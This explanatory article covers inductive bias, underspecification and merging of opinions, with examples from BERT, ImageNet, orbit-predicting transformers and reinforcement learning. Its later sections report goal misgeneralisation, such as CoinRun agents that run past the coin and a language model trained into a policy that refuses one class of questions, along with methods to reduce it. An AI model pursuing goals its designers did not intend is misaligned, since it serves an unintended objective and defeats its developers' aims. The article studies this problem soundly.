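More data can make up for a poor inductive bias only if the examples distinguish the right hypothesis from the alternatives. Suppose a learner compares two rules, and its prior gives the correct one 2^100 times less weight than the wrong one, so the correct rule starts B = 100 bits behind. Each new label changes the gap by log₂(p/q), where p is the label's probability under the correct rule and q is its probability under the wrong one. If the correct rule gains D bits per example on average, the two rules have equal weight after about B/D examples.

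For example, if one label in ten is wrong at random, a label is evidence only when the two rules disagree about the instance, and it then shifts the balance between them by log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The shift favours the correct rule nine times in ten, so the average gain is 2.54 bits. If the rules disagree on 2 per cent of instances, D is about 0.05.

| Instances on which the rules disagree | D, in bits per example | Examples needed to overcome 100 bits |
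|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 200 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 2,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.0005 | 200,000 |
| none | 0 | no number is enough |

Chance typically moves the crossing point in the second row by about 400 examples in either direction. Beyond the crossing point, the correct rule's lead grows by about 50 bits with every 1,000 examples. Squaring the prior odds, from 2^100 to 2^200, only doubles the number of examples needed. If the labels are never wrong, the prior hardly matters, because the first example on which the rules disagree eliminates the wrong one.

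A hypothesis with a prior weight of zero never recovers. Updating multiplies its weight by some number, and the result is always zero.

### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states it for a distribution P that produces an endless sequence of observations and a distribution Q that a learner uses to predict them. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then with probability 1 the learner's forecasts merge with the correct ones. Absolute continuity means that any event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. Merging means that, as observations accumulate, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any future event, however far ahead, shrinks to zero.

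A Bayesian mixture meets the condition if it gives the true distribution any positive weight. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is also essentially necessary.

Suppose a coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time, and the learner's prior is spread evenly over all values from 0 to 1. The single value 0.3 then has zero weight, so the learner gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly 0.3. No number of tosses changes that, although this outcome is certain. But the learner's forecasts for the next toss still converge on the right answer, because the prior gives weight to values close to 0.3, which lead to nearly the same forecasts. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the learner gives heads a probability of 301/1,002, or about 0.3004.

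*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that on a Bayesian reading, the theorem is only about beliefs. Someone who holds opinion P is sure that forecasts based on Q will merge with their own, but this doesn't guarantee anything about the world. The theorem also covers only forecasts of the sequence that the observations come from, so two learners can agree completely about that sequence and still disagree about everything outside it.

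### Hypotheses that agree wherever the training data come from

The hypothesis space is again the 243 conjunctions of five binary features, and the target is "feature 1 is 1", written 1????. The training source always gives features 1 and 2 the same value, so it produces only the 16 instances that begin with 00 or 11. Three conjunctions label all 16 correctly.

| Conjunction | Begins with 00 | Begins with 11 | Begins with 10 | Begins with 01 | Error if all 32 instances are equally likely |
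|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1???? (target) | negative | positive | positive | negative | 0 |
| 11??? | negative | positive | negative | negative | 1/4 |
| ?1??? | negative | positive | negative | positive | 1/2 |

D is zero between any two of these, so all three stay in the version space forever, and held-out examples from the same source can't separate them either. (Nor can examples separate "green" from "grue" before the date in Goodman's definition.) The choice therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias. A preference for the most specific hypothesis selects 11???. A preference for the fewest conditions leaves a tie between 1???? and ?1???, and something as arbitrary as search order may break it.

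D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.2 per day with an infectious period of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.6 with a period of 2 days. Early case counts therefore fit both equally well. But in the standard epidemic model the paper uses, about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the 10-day period, and about 1.5 per cent with the 2-day period.

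More data cannot replace inductive bias when the training data favour the wrong rule. Doctors often draw in ink around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, so a classifier that looks for ink does better on such photographs than one that ignores it. More photographs of the same kind only increase the ink classifier's lead over the rule the designer wants.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

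McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early demonstration with a large network in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on general text, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the usual test.

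The harder test used pairs of sentences that share their words but not their meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19 per cent. A copy that assumed a sentence implies any other sentence made of its words would score 0. The copies varied less on pairs that required understanding a passive sentence, where they shared a wrong rule and none scored above 4 per cent.

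D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in image classifiers. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Much more data did not remove the problem. The accuracy of copies of a larger network, first trained on about 300 million images, still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

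They also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together so often that it is hard to tell from one population's data which of them matters, so each predictor used a different selection of variants. All the predictors did about equally well on British test data. Their results varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and their ranking on the British data was almost unrelated to their ranking on these other people (a correlation of 0.135).

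Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they adapted one speech model six times with different random seeds. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The run that did best on the training-like recordings had the highest error rate on Common Voice.

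Separately trained language models can also grow more alike during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that such models give to each next token. Larger models first diverged and then slowly converged again late in training, but smaller models never reconverged. The models agreed more on frequent tokens than on rare ones, as one would expect if agreement depends on how much evidence about a token the training text contains.

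D may have been small but not zero in these experiments, because nobody can check every example in a large collection. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made it exactly zero. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In each of the million training strings, either the brackets were properly nested, as in `(()())`, or the numbers of opening and closing brackets differed. Counting the brackets therefore gave the same answers as checking the nesting. The team then tested the transformers on strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

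All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings like those in training. On the ambiguous strings, most either counted brackets or checked their nesting. A few single-layer networks instead used only the first bracket, which they did not do on ordinary strings. No single-layer network learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones could learn either rule, depending on the seed and other settings. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer networks towards counting, so a general preference for simple functions wouldn't be enough to predict which rule a network learns.

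### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Sometimes a model is trained to predict one quantity and later has to predict another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated sequences, totalling 20 billion tokens. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen. To test whether it had acquired Newtonian mechanics, they then trained it further on a few examples of a new task and examined how it generalised.

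In one test, researchers trained the network to predict the force on a planet, using data that included 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system. It predicted the other forces poorly. They then trained it further on 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was close to Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly.

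The planets' positions were weak evidence about the forces the transformer was tested on. The simulated planets don't affect one another, so they move in ellipses, and a network can continue an ellipse without calculating any force. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its own orbit, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. The comparison model was given the masses, but the transformer was given only positions, which barely reveal them. I think the result is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law, but weaker evidence that a transformer couldn't learn the law from more suitable data.

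Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. When they trained a model of the game to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. Different boards can allow the same moves, so predicting the next legal move doesn't require telling those boards apart.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) kept the task of predicting positions but changed the network's inductive bias. They gave it continuous coordinates instead of a separate token for each small interval, added noise to the past positions during training, and varied how many of those positions it could use. They then tried to calculate physical quantities from its internal activations with a linear formula.

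| Past positions available | Variation in force explained | Variation in the ellipse's shape explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With two positions, the network needs something very close to the force, because the force determines how far the next position departs from a straight line through the last two. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead. The networks with the longer history also made more accurate long-range predictions, so a designer who chose by test score would have chosen a network that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits, all around the same sun, and did not repeat the tests of learning new tasks, so their result shows which quantities the network represents but not that it would apply them to a new problem.

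### Goals that fit the training data

The same ambiguity can affect what an agent tries to do. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

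Such an agent may still collect the coin, since the coin often lies on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of this test. They concluded that the agents learned to detect the goal through a single, arbitrary colour channel of the image, and that a different random seed could change an agent's preference.

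Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They used multiple-choice questions marked either A or B, with the same questions under both marks. They first taught a small language model to answer about half the time as "Alice", who answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the reverse. Then they rewarded it for correct answers to A questions only. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions. Rewarding it on B questions had the opposite effect. Training strengthened a policy the model already had, although it could have learned to answer both kinds of question.

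They also analysed what happens when several policies earn the same reward. Under Bayesian updating, examples with D = 0 leave the ratio of two policies' weights unchanged. Under the idealised training they consider, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller grows. Each policy's weight depends on a score, which rises at a rate equal to the policy's weight times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two policies earn the same above-average reward, the score of the one with more weight therefore rises faster.

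Suppose three policies start with weights of 30, 20 and 50 per cent and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. By the time training has reduced the third to 1 per cent, the first has 82 per cent and the second 17. At their original ratio of 3 to 2, they would have 59 and 40. So when the data don't distinguish between two policies, training can amplify a slight initial bias toward one of them.

### More varied data, interventions and explicit biases

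McCoy and colleagues suggested richer training data and a stronger inductive bias as remedies for their result. Richer data helps if it includes cases where the surviving hypotheses disagree, because D is then positive. In the conjunction example, suppose features 1 and 2 differ in 1 per cent of training instances, and half of these begin with 10. One positive example that begins with 10 rules out both wrong conjunctions, and 598 random examples are enough for a 95 per cent chance of including one.

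In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at a random position in only 2 per cent of training levels. The levels already varied in many other ways, but none of that variation distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end.

The speech experiment shows the same contrast between more data and more informative data, though less clearly. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, the differences between seeds grew by a factor of 1.37. Training for three passes instead of one didn't reduce them either. Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced them on most measures, but this changed both the amount and the variety of data, and a separate test that held the amount fixed was inconclusive.

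A positive D may not be enough in practice, because training usually stops at a nearly optimal solution. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this for rewards between 0 and 1 in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If only 1 per cent of levels distinguish the intended goal from another one, an agent that pursues the other goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so a training method that accepts a shortfall of 0.01 may return that agent. In their experiments with three maze games, agents needed such levels to make up about 10 per cent of the total in two games and 1 per cent in the third.

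They reduced this requirement by searching for levels where the agent's reward fell furthest below the best possible. If an agent always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is, those are the levels with the cheese elsewhere, so the agent meets them more often and D rises. In the game with the cheese in the corner, 1 per cent was then enough. The strongest version, which also made small changes to levels and knew the best possible reward, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. With no such levels, it could work only by creating some through its changes. Of the versions that estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own attempts, one did worse than training on random levels in the most complex game.

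Changing a level in this way is an intervention, in which the experimenter creates an informative case instead of waiting for the source to produce one. In the conjunction example, the experimenter changes feature 2 of 11000 to 0 and asks for the label of 10000. With that one label, the experimenter can settle a question that any number of ordinary examples would have left open. In the epidemic example, the equivalent is to measure how long patients stay infectious. Both interventions require knowing what to vary, or at least a method that searches for it, and someone who can supply the correct answer for the new case.

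Varied data can help even while D stays at zero. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a small transformer that can solve its training task either by matching tokens or by a shortcut based on their positions. The shortcut gets every training sequence right, but the theorems show that training avoids it if the sequences are diverse enough. Both solutions still fit the diverse data, so which one training finds also depends on the training procedure's bias. Something similar may explain a result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a CoinRun level learned to find coins in the rest of it. Their training levels were also consistent with looking for coins only near the end.

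When no informative example is available, the remaining option is an explicit bias. Liu and colleagues used one when they limited the network to two past positions, which matches Newton's equations because they need only a position and a velocity. The restriction worked because the assumption was true of the orbits. If the force had also depended on where the planet had been a year earlier, the same restriction would have excluded the correct rule, and collecting more orbits would not have recovered it.
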